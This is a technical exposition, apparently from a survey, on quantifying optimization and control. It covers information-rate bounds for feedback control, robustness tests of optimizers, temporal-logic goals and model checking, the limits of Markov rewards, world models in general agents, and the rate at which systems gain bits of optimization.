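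Like the target tubes of Bertsekas and Rhodes, these measures concern guarantees. In *Invariance entropy, quasi-stationary measures and control sets*, Colonius (2017) introduced probability by drawing the inputs at random and averaging over a quasi-stationary distribution for Q. He showed that certain subsets of Q, identifiable by what the controller can reach from them, determine the resulting entropy. However, this entropy is defined for a controller's inputs and does not measure how much information it takes to hold a noisy system near a target most of the time.

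### The passive entropy rate

*Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) answers that question for systems in a steady state. Suppose a controller keeps the state of a noisy system in a fixed distribution ρ. If the controller stopped, the noise and the system's own drift would usually begin to spread the state out, and its entropy, which measures uncertainty about the state, would rise. The *passive entropy rate* is the rate of that rise at the moment control stops. Leighton and colleagues prove that the information rate is always at least this high.

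The derivation divides a short interval into two parts. The controller first moves the state from x to y, and then the passive dynamics move it from y to x′. In a steady state, x and x′ have the same entropy, so the entropy that the passive dynamics add equals the entropy that the controller removes, S(x) − S(y). The next step is to split each entropy into the information that the controller's actions carry about the state and the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows those actions. Given the latest action, y is just x shifted by a known amount, so this remaining uncertainty is the same for both. Subtracting gives

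S(x) − S(y) = I(x; latest action | past actions) + I(x; past actions) − I(y; all actions so far),

where I is mutual information, the bits that one quantity reveals about another. The passive dynamics know nothing of the actions, so they can only blur what the actions reveal, and I(y; all actions so far) is at least I(x′; all actions so far). In a steady state, this equals I(x; past actions). The last two terms therefore sum to zero or less, and the entropy added by the passive dynamics is at most the information behind the latest action. Letting the controller use the whole history of states can only increase that information. Dividing by the length of the interval gives the bound.

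Their simplest example is a single bit that flips at random, in either direction, at rate γ. A controller tries to keep it at 0. If the bit is 0 for a share ρ of the time, the bound is

information rate ≥ γ × (2ρ − 1) × log₂(ρ/(1 − ρ)) bits per unit time.

At γ = 1 and ρ = 0.7, the bound is 0.4 × 1.22, or 0.49 bits per unit time. The next table compares the bound with the improbability of the same result without a controller. That improbability follows from the large-deviation calculation for continuous time and equals (√ρ − √(1 − ρ))²/ln 2 when γ = 1.

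| Share of time correct | Least information rate | Improbability rate without control |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 90% | 2.54 bits | 0.58 bits |
| 99% | 6.50 bits | 1.16 bits |
| 99.9% | 9.94 bits | 1.35 bits |
| 100% | No limit | 1.44 bits |

The improbability levels off because a bit can stay correct by chance if it never flips, and the probability of this falls by a factor of e per unit time. Under control, noise still flips the bit once per unit time on average, and the controller has to notice and undo each flip. To keep the bit correct 99.9 percent of the time, it must do this within about a thousandth of a time unit. It must therefore know the time of each flip to that precision, which takes about 10 bits, and each further factor of ten in accuracy takes 3.3 more bits.

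The IN/OUT system shows the same difference step by step. If a controller checks the system after every step and immediately puts it back whenever it has left IN, the improbability of staying IN is 0.136 bits per step, the surprise of the single outcome "did not leave". But the controller has to learn whether the system left, and the average surprise over both outcomes is 0.91 × 0.136 + 0.09 × 3.47, or 0.44 bits per step. Most of this comes from the rare departures. Checking every half-step requires 0.54 bits per full step, and checking every tenth of a step requires 0.77. The improbability of staying IN hardly changes, remaining below 0.137 bits per step however fine the record is.

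The conditioned baseline would prevent departures from the region. A controller that can only correct departures after they happen produces histories in which the system repeatedly leaves and returns. The faster the controller brings the system back, the more information it needs.

The best controller for the noisy bit sometimes flips a correct bit to the wrong value. At ρ = 0.7, it does this at rate 3/7 and flips a wrong bit back at rate 7/3. Leighton and colleagues found that this takes less information than acting only on wrong bits, at rate 4/3, because the controller's actions reveal less about the state. The controller imitates the passive flips running backwards in time and meets the bound exactly. Such *time reversal* is optimal whenever the passive dynamics are the same in every state, and they conjecture that it is close to optimal in most other cases.

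A more physical example is a Brownian particle, a speck that random collisions jostle, on a surface shaped like a hill with a circular valley around it. Suppose the controller has to keep the particle near the top of the hill. Because a particle slides off in either direction, the data-rate theorem gives a threshold of 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per unit time, however close the particle has to stay. The new bound depends on the target. If m is the mean squared distance from the top, in units where the valley lies at distance 1, the bound of Leighton and colleagues rearranges to

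information rate ≥ 4/m + 2 − 4m nats per unit time.

Achieving an m of 1 takes at least 2.9 bits, an m of 0.5 takes at least 11.5, and an m of 0.1 takes at least 60. An untouched particle has an m of about 1.6, because the valley catches it. If the target is instead a point in the valley, the data-rate theorem gives no bound, since a particle without noise would stay there. But noise pushes the real particle along the valley, so keeping it near one point again takes more information the closer it has to stay.

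The same calculation applies to a bacterium that swims towards food. The model bacterium moves at constant speed in two dimensions while random turning, with coefficient D, disturbs its heading. Its performance is its average speed up the gradient as a share of its full speed. If I is the information rate in nats per unit time, the best performance is about √(I/2D) at low rates and about 1 − D/2I at high rates. Swimming up the gradient at a tenth of full speed takes about 0.02D nats per unit time, and nine tenths takes about 5D, or 250 times as much. *E. coli* runs straight and then tumbles into a random new direction, which performs much worse than the optimum. Other bacteria, such as *Vibrio cholerae*, reverse direction instead. Leighton and colleagues prove that for a swimmer that can sense only how well its heading matches the gradient, reversing is the best strategy at very low information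 rates, and remembering past headings does not help there. They cite estimates that real bacteria use about a hundredth of a bit per second, and think it plausible that some species evolved to the optimum. This is suggestive, but the model assumes a perfect sensor of one quantity and no penalty for turning, and even a good fit would not show that information limited the bacteria's ancestors.

The bound applies only to steady states, so it does not cover reaching a target by a deadline, a case Leighton and colleagues suggest for future work. It is also uninformative when the goal is to spread a system more widely than it would spread on its own, because the passive entropy rate is then negative and the controller can succeed by adding noise without measuring the system.

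### The ball in the bowl

A ball at the bottom of a bowl can stay there for years. If the baseline includes the bowl, the ball would have stayed anyway, and the escape rate and the score are both 0. If the baseline has a tilted board instead, the ball would have rolled off at once, and staying for the same time gives a score of many bits. The score includes the effect of whatever the baseline leaves out, so it can't be used to determine whether the bowl, the potter or nobody keeps the ball in place.

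Information rates do not depend on this choice in the same way, because a bowl can hold a ball without observing it. Suppose that noise shakes a particle in a bowl-shaped trap, and that its position has a variance of 1 when nothing else controls it. Leighton and colleagues show that keeping the variance at s takes at least 1/s − 1 nats per unit time. Keeping it at 1 takes no information, and keeping it at 0.2 takes at least 4 nats (5.8 bits) per unit time. The trap alone holds the variance at 1, so a controller needs information only to reduce it further. But a person who digs a bowl and puts a ball in it has still arranged for the ball to stay, and a measure that counts only information used during the stay leaves out that contribution.

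Alex Flint, a writer on AI safety, has proposed disturbing a system to see whether it recovers, a test that needs no baseline. In his definition, an optimizing system tends to move to a small set of target states from any state in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something pushes it off course on the way. A program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate passes the test. If someone overwrites the estimate with another number, the program needs more rounds but reaches the same answer. A team of builders also passes, because they will replace a wall that someone removes. Billiard balls fail because nudging one changes where they all stop, and a satellite fails because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

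In the IN/OUT system, the test distinguishes between devices that would get the same score over a stretch with no departures. The latch described above keeps the system IN for an average of 100 steps instead of 11. But if someone pushes the system OUT, the latch does nothing to bring it back, and the system returns after about 100 steps, as it would without the latch. A controller that puts the system back within a step passes easily.

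The ball in the bowl also passes the test, since it rolls back after a push. Flint accepts this and treats optimization as a matter of degree. Adding a robot to guard the ball makes the system sturdier, because the robot can also lift the ball over a barrier, although cutting one of the robot's wires may disable it. Flint also asks how small a change would redirect the system to a different target. Changing a few memory cells can redirect a robot, but moving the ball's resting place requires reshaping the bowl. This comparison helps distinguish the two, but it doesn't measure how strongly either one holds its present target.

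Whoever applies the test still has to make choices, above all which disturbances to try. The set of starting states also matters. If we add irrelevant variables to a system's description, and the system resets them to zero at every step, the basin grows but the system is no better at anything. A definition that requires the basin to be larger than the target also excludes a guard who only tries to keep a chess position undisturbed and gives up as soon as someone moves a piece.

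Bostock measures how strongly one part of a system suppresses disturbances. Bostock (2023), in *Mathematically Defined Optimization Captures a Lot of Useful Information*, takes a network of causes and effects and chooses an earlier variable p, a later variable f and a part A of the network. The measure compares how much f changes with a tiny change in p when A can respond, and how much it changes when A repeats exactly what it did in the original history:

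Op(A; p, f) = −log₂(df/dp with A responding ÷ df/dp with A frozen).

Suppose a thermostat closes 1 percent of the gap between a room's temperature and 20 degrees every minute, and the room gains or loses heat no other way. If the room starts a tenth of a degree warmer, the difference an hour later is 0.055 degrees. If the heater instead kept the same output as in the original run, the difference would still be 0.1. The thermostat's Op over the hour is 0.87 bits. It grows in proportion to time, by 0.0145 bits per minute, as the score for staying in a region does. A heater on a timer scores 0 because its output does not depend on the temperature. A part can therefore have a nonzero score only if it has some information about p, as Bostock also points out.

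Real heaters have limited power. Suppose a heater's output rises in proportion to the gap within a narrow band around 20 degrees, and the heater runs at full power outside it. Two rooms far below the band warm at the same speed, so the difference between them does not shrink and Op is 0. Bostock suggests adding up Op over a range of conditions to measure the optimizer's power. In this example, the sum over the band depends only on the heater's maximum output, because a narrower band corrects deviations faster but covers fewer temperatures, and the two effects cancel.

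Op measures how well a system corrects differences, so it can stay the same even when the system misses its target. If the room loses 0.05 degrees a minute through the walls, the thermostat settles at 15 degrees instead of 20, but its Op is unchanged because two rooms that start at different temperatures still converge just as fast. The formula also fails if the thermostat overcorrects, so that a room that is too warm becomes too cold. The ratio is then negative and has no logarithm, but ignoring the sign easily fixes this. The choice of A is a harder problem. If A is the bowl's shape, which does not change as the ball moves, freezing it makes no difference and the bowl scores 0. If A is the force that the bowl exerts on the ball, freezing it removes the pull towards the centre and the bowl scores like a thermostat.

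*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished note, uses the term "constraint" instead of "optimization". It considers a set of constraints C, the states compatible with C, and a rule that maps each state to all the states that could follow it. For a yes-or-no target, C *t-robustly constrains* the system if every state that could arise after t steps lies in the target region. The note then describes this as keeping the system in the region for at least time t, but the formula tests only the state at step t. It would therefore accept a system that leaves the region at step 3 and is certain to be back at step t. To match the description, the condition has to hold at every step up to t, which makes it the guaranteed target tube of Bertsekas and Rhodes with an unchanging region.

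The definition rules out even a small chance of leaving the region. The latch fails at t = 1 because the system could leave at the first step, though it does so only one time in a hundred. The note lists transition probabilities as a possible extension, which would make escape rate the natural measure of a constraint. The note also rejects Flint's definition as "way too lenient" because it includes a ball that rolls downhill and settles. But a bowl keeps a ball in the target region for any t, so it fully meets the note's own definition of a constraint, though it no longer counts as optimization.

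Constraints can fail, as when a latch rusts or a thermostat's battery runs out. The note proposes a second level, in which the constraints are the state of another system that has its own constraints to keep them in place. The escape rate of a region over a decade may then depend less on how well the latch holds than on whether anyone oils it.

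## Goals written in temporal logic

A target tube fixes where a system must be at each step, but many goals leave the timing open. For example, a doctor may want a patient to go three days in a row without a fever at some point in the next month. Because the three days can begin at any time, no list of daily regions can express this goal, but a *temporal-logic specification* can. It is a formula that is true or false of a whole history, and the histories that make it true form the set E used for the score. The most common language for such formulas is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking how programs behave.

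### The operators

An LTL formula starts from statements about a single moment, such as "the system is IN". It combines them with "and", "or", "not" and four operators that refer to time:

- X φ, "next": φ is true at the next step.
- F φ, "eventually": φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ, "always": φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.

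Temporal logic needs only the operators "next" and "until". *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) notes that "eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "not φ" never happens. A time bound limits how far an operator looks ahead, so F≤10 φ requires φ to be true within 10 steps, and G≤10 φ requires it to be true now and for 10 further steps. The table gives the baseline probabilities of some formulas for an IN/OUT system that starts OUT. The breakdown row uses the variant from the section on deadlines, in which an OUT system also breaks down permanently with probability 0.02 per step.

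| Formula | In plain words | Baseline probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F≤10 IN | Reach IN within 10 steps | 0.096 | 3.39 bits |
| F G IN | Reach IN at some point and never leave again | 0 | Infinite |
| G F IN | Return to IN again and again, without end | 1 | 0 |
| (not BROKEN) U IN | Reach IN before breaking down | 0.33 | 1.58 bits |
| F≤100 G≤100 IN | Within 100 steps, begin a stay that lasts 100 further steps | 0.000073 | 13.7 bits |

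Swapping the operators F (eventually) and G (always) can change a goal completely. An untouched system always achieves G F IN but never achieves F G IN. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give examples of goals written in temporal logic from standard test problems. Balancing a pole on a cart is "always up", driving a car to the top of a hill is "eventually at the goal", and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is "eventually always up".

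Formulas about an infinite future give uninformative scores for a system like this one, because the system, left alone, always eventually leaves IN and always eventually returns. Any controller that achieves G F IN (visiting IN infinitely often) scores 0, and any controller that achieves F G IN (eventually staying IN forever) scores infinity, however good the controller is. Adding a time bound makes the score useful. If the system must visit IN at least once in every 51 consecutive steps, the score grows by about 0.035 bits per step, about a quarter of the rate for staying IN without a break.

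### Turning a formula into a probability

The probability of a formula is the total probability of all the histories that satisfy it. The standard way to compute it has three steps:

1. Turn the formula into an *automaton*, a machine with a finite memory that reads a history one step at a time and updates its memory by fixed rules.
2. Run the automaton alongside the system, so that the combined state consists of the system's state and the automaton's memory.
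3. Compute the probability that the combined system reaches a memory state in which the formula is certain to hold.

The memory is the record of the past described in the section on combining scores, limited to what is needed to evaluate the formula. For "reach IN before breaking down", three memory states are enough: undecided, succeeded and failed.

For F≤100 G≤100 IN, the automaton counts the steps in the current visit to IN. The count is 0 when the system is OUT, 1 when it enters IN, and 101 when it has stayed for 100 further steps. The stay must begin by step 100, so the formula is true exactly when the count reaches 101 by step 200. This is a reachability problem with a deadline, which the backward recursion can solve with 102 combined states and about 40,000 multiplications.

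This particular answer can also be worked out by hand. The system enters IN at step t if it was OUT at step t − 1 and then moved, which has probability 0.01 × P(OUT at step t − 1). These probabilities for steps 1 to 100 add up to 0.91, the expected number of entries. Each entry leads to a stay of 100 further steps with probability 0.91¹⁰⁰. Two entries by step 100 cannot both succeed, because a successful stay lasts beyond step 100, so the probabilities simply add:

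P₀(F≤100 G≤100 IN) = 0.91 × 0.91¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000073,

which is 13.7 bits. (The expected number of entries happens to equal the probability of staying for one step.)

Being IN from step 10 to step 110 scored 17.5 bits, 3.8 bits more than an equally long stay that can begin at any step up to 100. With the fixed start, a system has a probability of only 0.065 of being IN at step 10. With the flexible start, it makes 0.91 attempts on average, which is 14 times as many chances, and log₂ 14 is 3.8. Every history that is IN from step 10 to step 110 also satisfies the looser formula, so the looser formula can never give it a higher score. If the stay could begin at any step up to 1,000, the score would fall to 10.4 bits. With no deadline it would be 0, because an untouched system eventually has such a stay by luck.

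The same calculation gives p for a controller. The lever that raises the chance of entering to 0.05 per step produces 3.3 entries on average instead of 0.91, so its log ratio is 1.9 bits. The latch that lowers the chance of leaving to 0.01 produces slightly fewer entries, but it makes the formula true with probability 0.26, a log ratio of 11.8 bits. For this goal, lowering the chance of leaving helps much more than raising the chance of entering.

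Formulas without a time bound take more care, because the automaton may never reach a memory state that settles whether the formula holds. For G F IN, the automaton instead specifies which memory states must recur forever. A combined system with finitely many states eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Each such group either satisfies the condition or doesn't, so the probability that the formula holds is the probability of reaching a group that does. In the worst case, however, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

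A policy for a temporal goal may also need the automaton's memory, because the best action can depend on which parts of the goal the system has already achieved. For example, a courier who must go to a bank and then a post office should behave differently at the same street corner before and after visiting the bank.

### What model checkers can handle

A *probabilistic model checker* automates these steps. It takes a model and a formula and computes the formula's probability, or checks whether the probability exceeds a threshold. Many tools use *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), whose formulas are statements about a state and can contain thresholds inside other thresholds. For example,

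P≥0.5 [F≤100 P≥0.3 [G≤100 IN]]

is true of a state if, with probability at least 0.5, the system will within 100 steps reach a state from which it has a probability of at least 0.3 of staying IN for 100 further steps. With the latch, this is true of OUT. The system reaches IN in time with probability 0.63, and from there it stays with probability 0.37. The probability that the whole stay takes place is still only 0.26. A PCTL formula of this kind thus concerns having good prospects, while the corresponding LTL formula concerns what actually happens.

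Storm, an open-source tool about ten years old, is a current probabilistic model checker. PRISM is an older one, and many tools share its input language. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates Storm on First Orchard, a board game in which children try to pick 16 pieces of fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A die decides whether the players pick a given fruit, choose one themselves or move the raven. The model has about 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.63. The game lasts between 20.9 and 22.3 rounds on average, depending on how the players choose.

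Storm can also compute the chance of winning within a given number of rounds, or given that the raven comes within one step of the orchard (0.32), and it can find the longest expected game among policies that win at least 60 percent of the time. It can also test a fixed policy against a different goal. The policy that is best for winning has a 0.77 chance of collecting all the cherries before the raven arrives, while a policy designed for that goal has a 0.91 chance. With the winning policy as the baseline, the log ratio of these probabilities is 0.24 bits.

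Storm also accepts transition probabilities that are only known to lie in a range. Volk and colleagues let each face of the die have a probability anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6. The best chance of winning is then 0.80 if the uncertainty works in the players' favour and 0.43 if it works against them. They note that this uncertainty affects the chance of winning much more than the players' choices do.

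If the players cannot see the full state, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, so Storm computes upper and lower bounds. In a version where someone secretly steals fruit before the game starts, both bounds are 0.660, compared with 0.666 for players who can see the trees.

Model checkers also have a tolerance for numerical error, which defaults to 10⁻⁶ in Storm. When Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1, Storm returned 0.58 instead of 0.63 for the full game. A baseline probability of a few in a million needs a tighter tolerance than the default.

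### Distance from failure

For systems with measurable quantities, such as temperatures and speeds, engineers often use *signal temporal logic* (STL). *RTAMT* (2025) describes STL as extending LTL with operators over real time and with numerical conditions, such as "the temperature is at least 18 degrees". Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas, and then Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler, gave formulas about such quantities a *robustness value* in addition to a verdict of true or false. This value measures how far a history is from changing the verdict.

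*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists the main rules for computing robustness. The robustness of "x is at least c" is x − c. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" is a long chain of "and", so it takes the smallest value in its window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

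Suppose a room's hourly temperatures are 16, 17, 19, 20 and 18.5 degrees, and the goal is to start, within two hours, a two-hour period at 18 degrees or more. If the period starts at the first reading, its worst margin is −2 degrees. Starting an hour later gives −1, and starting two hours later gives 0.5. "Eventually" takes the best of these, so the robustness is 0.5 degrees. The formula is true if the robustness is positive and false if it is negative. *Logical Signal Processing* (2020) also states that the formula has the same truth value for any signal that differs from the original by less than the size of the robustness value. Here, the goal still holds if every reading is wrong by less than half a degree.

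This margin does not measure improbability. Suppose a heater has to keep a room at 18 degrees or more all night. Without heating, the room's lowest temperature is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1 on a mild night, and a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2 on a freezing night.

| Night | Lowest temperature with the heater | Robustness | Probability of success without heating | Score |
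|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 21 degrees | 3 degrees | 0.977 | 0.03 bits |
| Freezing | 18.5 degrees | 0.5 degrees | 0.00135 | 9.5 bits |

Robustness ranks the mild night above the freezing night, and improbability gives the opposite order, because robustness has no baseline. It measures how safe the room was, while improbability measures how unlikely that result would have been without the heater. Switching to Fahrenheit would multiply both robustness values by 1.8 and leave the improbability in bits unchanged. Robustness also mixes units when a formula combines several quantities, and whether 2 degrees is smaller than 5 percentage points of humidity depends on the scales.

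Robustness can, however, serve as the ordering that an optimization score requires, with larger margins counting as better. The mild night then scores 2.7 bits and the freezing night 10.8. On any single night, the score and the margin rank histories in the same order, because reaching a larger margin is never more probable than reaching a smaller one.

Robustness adds nothing for the IN/OUT system, because there is no distance between IN and OUT. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2015) points out that the results of Fainekos and Pappas and of Donzé and Maler require continuous-valued signals. Even with such signals, the robustness of "always" depends only on the worst moment, so a room that drops to 17 degrees for one minute scores worse than one that stays at 17.9 all night. Later variants change this. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) uses averages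 over time, and *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (2015) defines an averaged "eventually" that gives a higher value the sooner the goal comes true.

### Verdicts and finite records

A history either satisfies a plain formula or fails it. A system that begins its stay on time but leaves after 99 further steps instead of 100 fails F≤100 G≤100 IN, just like a system that never enters IN. One remedy is to use a family of formulas, one for each length of stay, and score a history by the strictest formula it satisfies. The 99-step stay then scores 13.6 bits. Another is to give several formulas weights and add up the weights of those the history satisfies, but somebody has to choose the weights.

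Without time bounds, a finite record may not be enough to decide whether a formula is true. Entering IN once confirms F IN, but no finite record can refute it, because the system might still enter later. One step OUT refutes G IN, but no finite record can confirm it. A finite record can neither confirm nor refute G F IN. With a time bound, the formula can always be decided by a known step. For an unfinished record, *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) uses an interval of robustness values that covers every possible continuation.

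The choice of formula also limits what an agent can learn. Yang and colleagues studied learners that observe an environment's transitions and must then produce a nearly optimal policy with high confidence. The number of observations may depend on the required accuracy, the confidence and the size of the environment, but not on its unknown transition probabilities. They proved that such learning is possible in every environment if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true.

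Their argument uses two environments. In one, each attempt at action 1 leads to the goal with probability p, each attempt at action 2 leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. In the other, the actions are swapped. The learner must see at least one of these rare transitions to know which action is right, and the chance of seeing one in N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. To be right with 90 percent confidence, it needs at least log 0.2 / log(1 − p) attempts, which is about 1,600 if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of attempts is enough.

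Yang and colleagues then tested existing algorithms and found that the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001. The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every environment, so a learner may still do well in a particular one. A guarantee is possible for an unbounded formula if the learner knows the smallest transition probability in advance. Otherwise, the simplest solution is to add a deadline to the formula.

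### Goals that reward functions cannot express

In reinforcement learning, a reward function usually sets the goal. The function is *Markov* if each reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

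The IN/OUT system provides a small example. Suppose the goal is to be in the same position at step 3 as at step 1. This is easy to write in LTL:

(X IN and X X X IN) or (X not IN and X X X not IN).

Among histories that are IN at step 2, the total reward must be higher for ending IN if the system was IN at step 1, and higher for ending OUT if it was OUT at step 1. But the reward for the last step depends only on the states at steps 2 and 3, so it cannot favour a different ending depending on step 1.

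In an example from Abel and colleagues, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If a Markov reward makes always going north and always going east both optimal, it also makes going north in some squares and east in others optimal, because it scores each choice separately. They also describe a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a reward function exists for a given task and constructs one if it does. When they tried random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, nearly every setting had some sets that no Markov reward could express.

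These limits depend on what counts as the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) emphasizes that the results of Abel and colleagues concern rewards that are Markov in the environment's own states. If the state also recorded the position at step 1, a reward at step 3 could express the goal above. The automaton's memory records the history needed for any formula with a time bound. Yang and colleagues prove their positive result for bounded formulas by adding such a memory to the state and rewarding success. Extra memory does not remove every difficulty. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) finds that Markov rewards cannot express many tasks that have several objectives, involve attitudes to risk, or are modal, meaning that they concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

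### Goals that define a general agent

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use temporal logic to define what it means for an agent to be general. In *General agents contain world models*, a simple goal is to reach some set of states, or to take some action in them, now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n simple goals that the agent must achieve in order has *depth* n, and a composite goal consists of alternative sequences joined by "or". An agent is general up to depth n, with *failure rate* f, if for every such goal

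P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − f) × P(the best policy achieves it).

Their theorem is that such an agent's policy contains a model of its environment. Suppose that the environment has finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent sees the full state and acts without randomness. For any transition with probability P, someone who can only observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can compute an estimate whose error is at most

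√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f))).

In the IN/OUT system, we can estimate how often the lever works by giving the agent a goal with two alternatives. At the first step, it can pull the lever and succeed if at most k of the next 100 pulls from OUT lead to IN, or leave the lever alone and succeed if more than k do. Each pull works with probability 0.05, so the probability that at most 4 work is 0.44, and the probability that at most 5 work is 0.62. The best agent therefore leaves the lever alone for k up to 4 and switches to pulling it at k = 5, which gives an estimate of about 5 in 100. An agent with a higher failure rate may switch a little too early or too late.

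The guarantee becomes useful only at great depth. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 50, the bound on the error for the lever is 0.046, almost as large as the probability. Reducing the bound to 0.01 requires a depth of more than 1,000. Agents that pursue only next-step goals need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal behaviour on these goals puts no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

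They also trained an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the estimates were still accurate on average and improved with depth at the predicted rate. The result shows that the information can be recovered from the policy but, as they acknowledge, not that the agent uses it to plan.

This definition of competence compares the agent with the best policy, whereas optimization power compares it with a baseline. A policy that flips a coin at every step achieves the goal about the lever half the time for any k, because it chooses each alternative with probability one half and eventually makes the 100 pulls. The best agent's log ratio against this policy is therefore at most 1 bit, and only 0.30 bits at k = 5. The goals test whether the agent knows the odds, but achieving them requires almost no ability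 to bring about improbable outcomes.

The definition may also be too strict. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a deterministic agent that acts only on its current state and is not optimal will do worse than the definition allows on some goal, possibly a very deep one. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does 5 percent worse than the best policy at each of 100 independent stages succeeds only 0.6 percent as often. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. Their algorithm takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can check an agent against a known environment but cannot discover an unknown one.

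*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that cannot see the full state. The latter may achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes attributes this odd result to the lack of a time limit. After the first choice, wandering at random is as good as any other policy, because the agent will eventually complete the required attempts. He suggests that the result might no longer hold if slow success counted for less than fast success.

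## How fast a system improves

Dividing the bits by the time it takes to achieve them is one way to make slow success count for less than fast success. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair proposes reserving "optimization power" for bits of optimization per unit time, by analogy with physics, where power is energy per unit time. Dovetail, a research group in the theory of agency, adopts this usage in its wiki entry on *Optimization*. Yudkowsky uses the term for the bits themselves, so "rate" is less confusing.

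### Rates and curves

If a system goes from state x at time s to state y at time t, its average rate is

average rate = Ω(y|x) / (t − s),

the relative optimization divided by the duration. The momentary rate is the same quantity for a single step. Both need a fixed baseline, since otherwise the rate can be negative for a system that has not changed. With the long-run baseline of 0.1, an IN/OUT system that enters at step 10 and stays has a momentary rate of 3.32 bits at that step and 0 at every other. Its average rate is 0.33 bits per step over the first 10 steps and 0.033 over the first 100.

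Altair also suggests plotting the bits over the whole trajectory, and sketches three curves. The first rises exponentially. He considers this pattern extremely common and suspects there are theorems about which systems produce it. The second is the investor's curve from the section on combining scores, which sinks before it overtakes the first. The third stays low for a long time and then shoots up. He likens it to a "fast takeoff", a sudden surge in an AI system's abilities, and notes that an agent could produce it by gathering knowledge and resources until it is time to use them. He gives the loss curve in machine learning, which plots a model's error during training, as an everyday example of such trajectories.

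The shape of a curve depends on both the system and the ordering. Altair's rocket scores nothing until its samples are safely on Earth, so its curve stays flat and then jumps, even if the rocket flies steadily. The IN/OUT system can only produce jumps. A late jump is therefore weak evidence that an agent was deliberately waiting, unless the ordering also gives credit for partial success.

### Equal steps and unequal bits

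Even with a fine-grained ordering, equal steps can add different numbers of bits. For example, if 20 fair coins are tossed and more heads ranks higher, ten heads scores 0.77 bits, because 59 percent of tosses do at least that well. Fifteen heads scores 5.6 bits, 19 heads scores 15.6, and 20 heads scores 20, so the last head alone adds 4.4 bits. Altair points out in *Introduction to optimization* that all heads on n coins scores n bits, but one head fewer scores less than n − 1.

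Suppose a machine starts with ten heads and turns over one tail at every step. Its physical speed is constant, but its momentary rate rises from 0.51 bits at the first step to 4.39 at the tenth, growing by 22 to 38 percent with each step. Its score therefore rises roughly exponentially. An exponential curve can thus come from better states being rarer towards the top of the ordering.

A less capable machine picks one coin at random, turns it over, and turns it back if there are now fewer heads. Computer scientists call this method randomized local search. The task is equivalent to OneMax, which is maximizing the number of ones in a string of bits. With k tails left, the machine needs 20/k tries on average to pick one of them.

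| Heads now | Score | Bits for the next head | Average tries for the next head | Bits per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 1.99 | 0.94 | 2.5 | 0.37 |
| 15 | 5.59 | 1.81 | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| 17 | 9.60 | 2.68 | 6.7 | 0.40 |
| 19 | 15.61 | 4.39 | 20.0 | 0.22 |

Measured in heads flipped, this machine's progress slows by a factor of ten. Measured in bits, it speeds up until the machine has 15 heads and then slows down again, staying within a factor of about two throughout. Both descriptions are correct, but only the second reflects how much harder the last heads are to get by chance. For the same reason, a training run whose loss curve has nearly flattened may still be gaining bits, if few models have a loss that low.

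### What random search achieves

The simplest way to judge whether a third of a bit per try is fast is to compare it with a system that draws states at random from the baseline and keeps the best one so far.

If the ordering has no ties, a random draw lands in the top tenth of the baseline with probability one tenth, in the top hundredth with probability one hundredth, and so on. A single draw therefore scores at least s bits with probability 2⁻ˢ. This is the distribution of the lifetime of a light bulb that is equally likely to fail at every moment, however old it is. In nats, the average lifetime is 1. The best of n draws corresponds to the last of n bulbs to fail. While all n are burning, the average wait for the first failure is 1/n. The survivors are as good as new, so the next wait averages 1/(n − 1), and the wait for the last bulb averages 1. The total is the harmonic number

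H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

and dividing by ln 2 converts it from nats to bits. The best of n random draws thus scores H_n / ln 2 bits on average.

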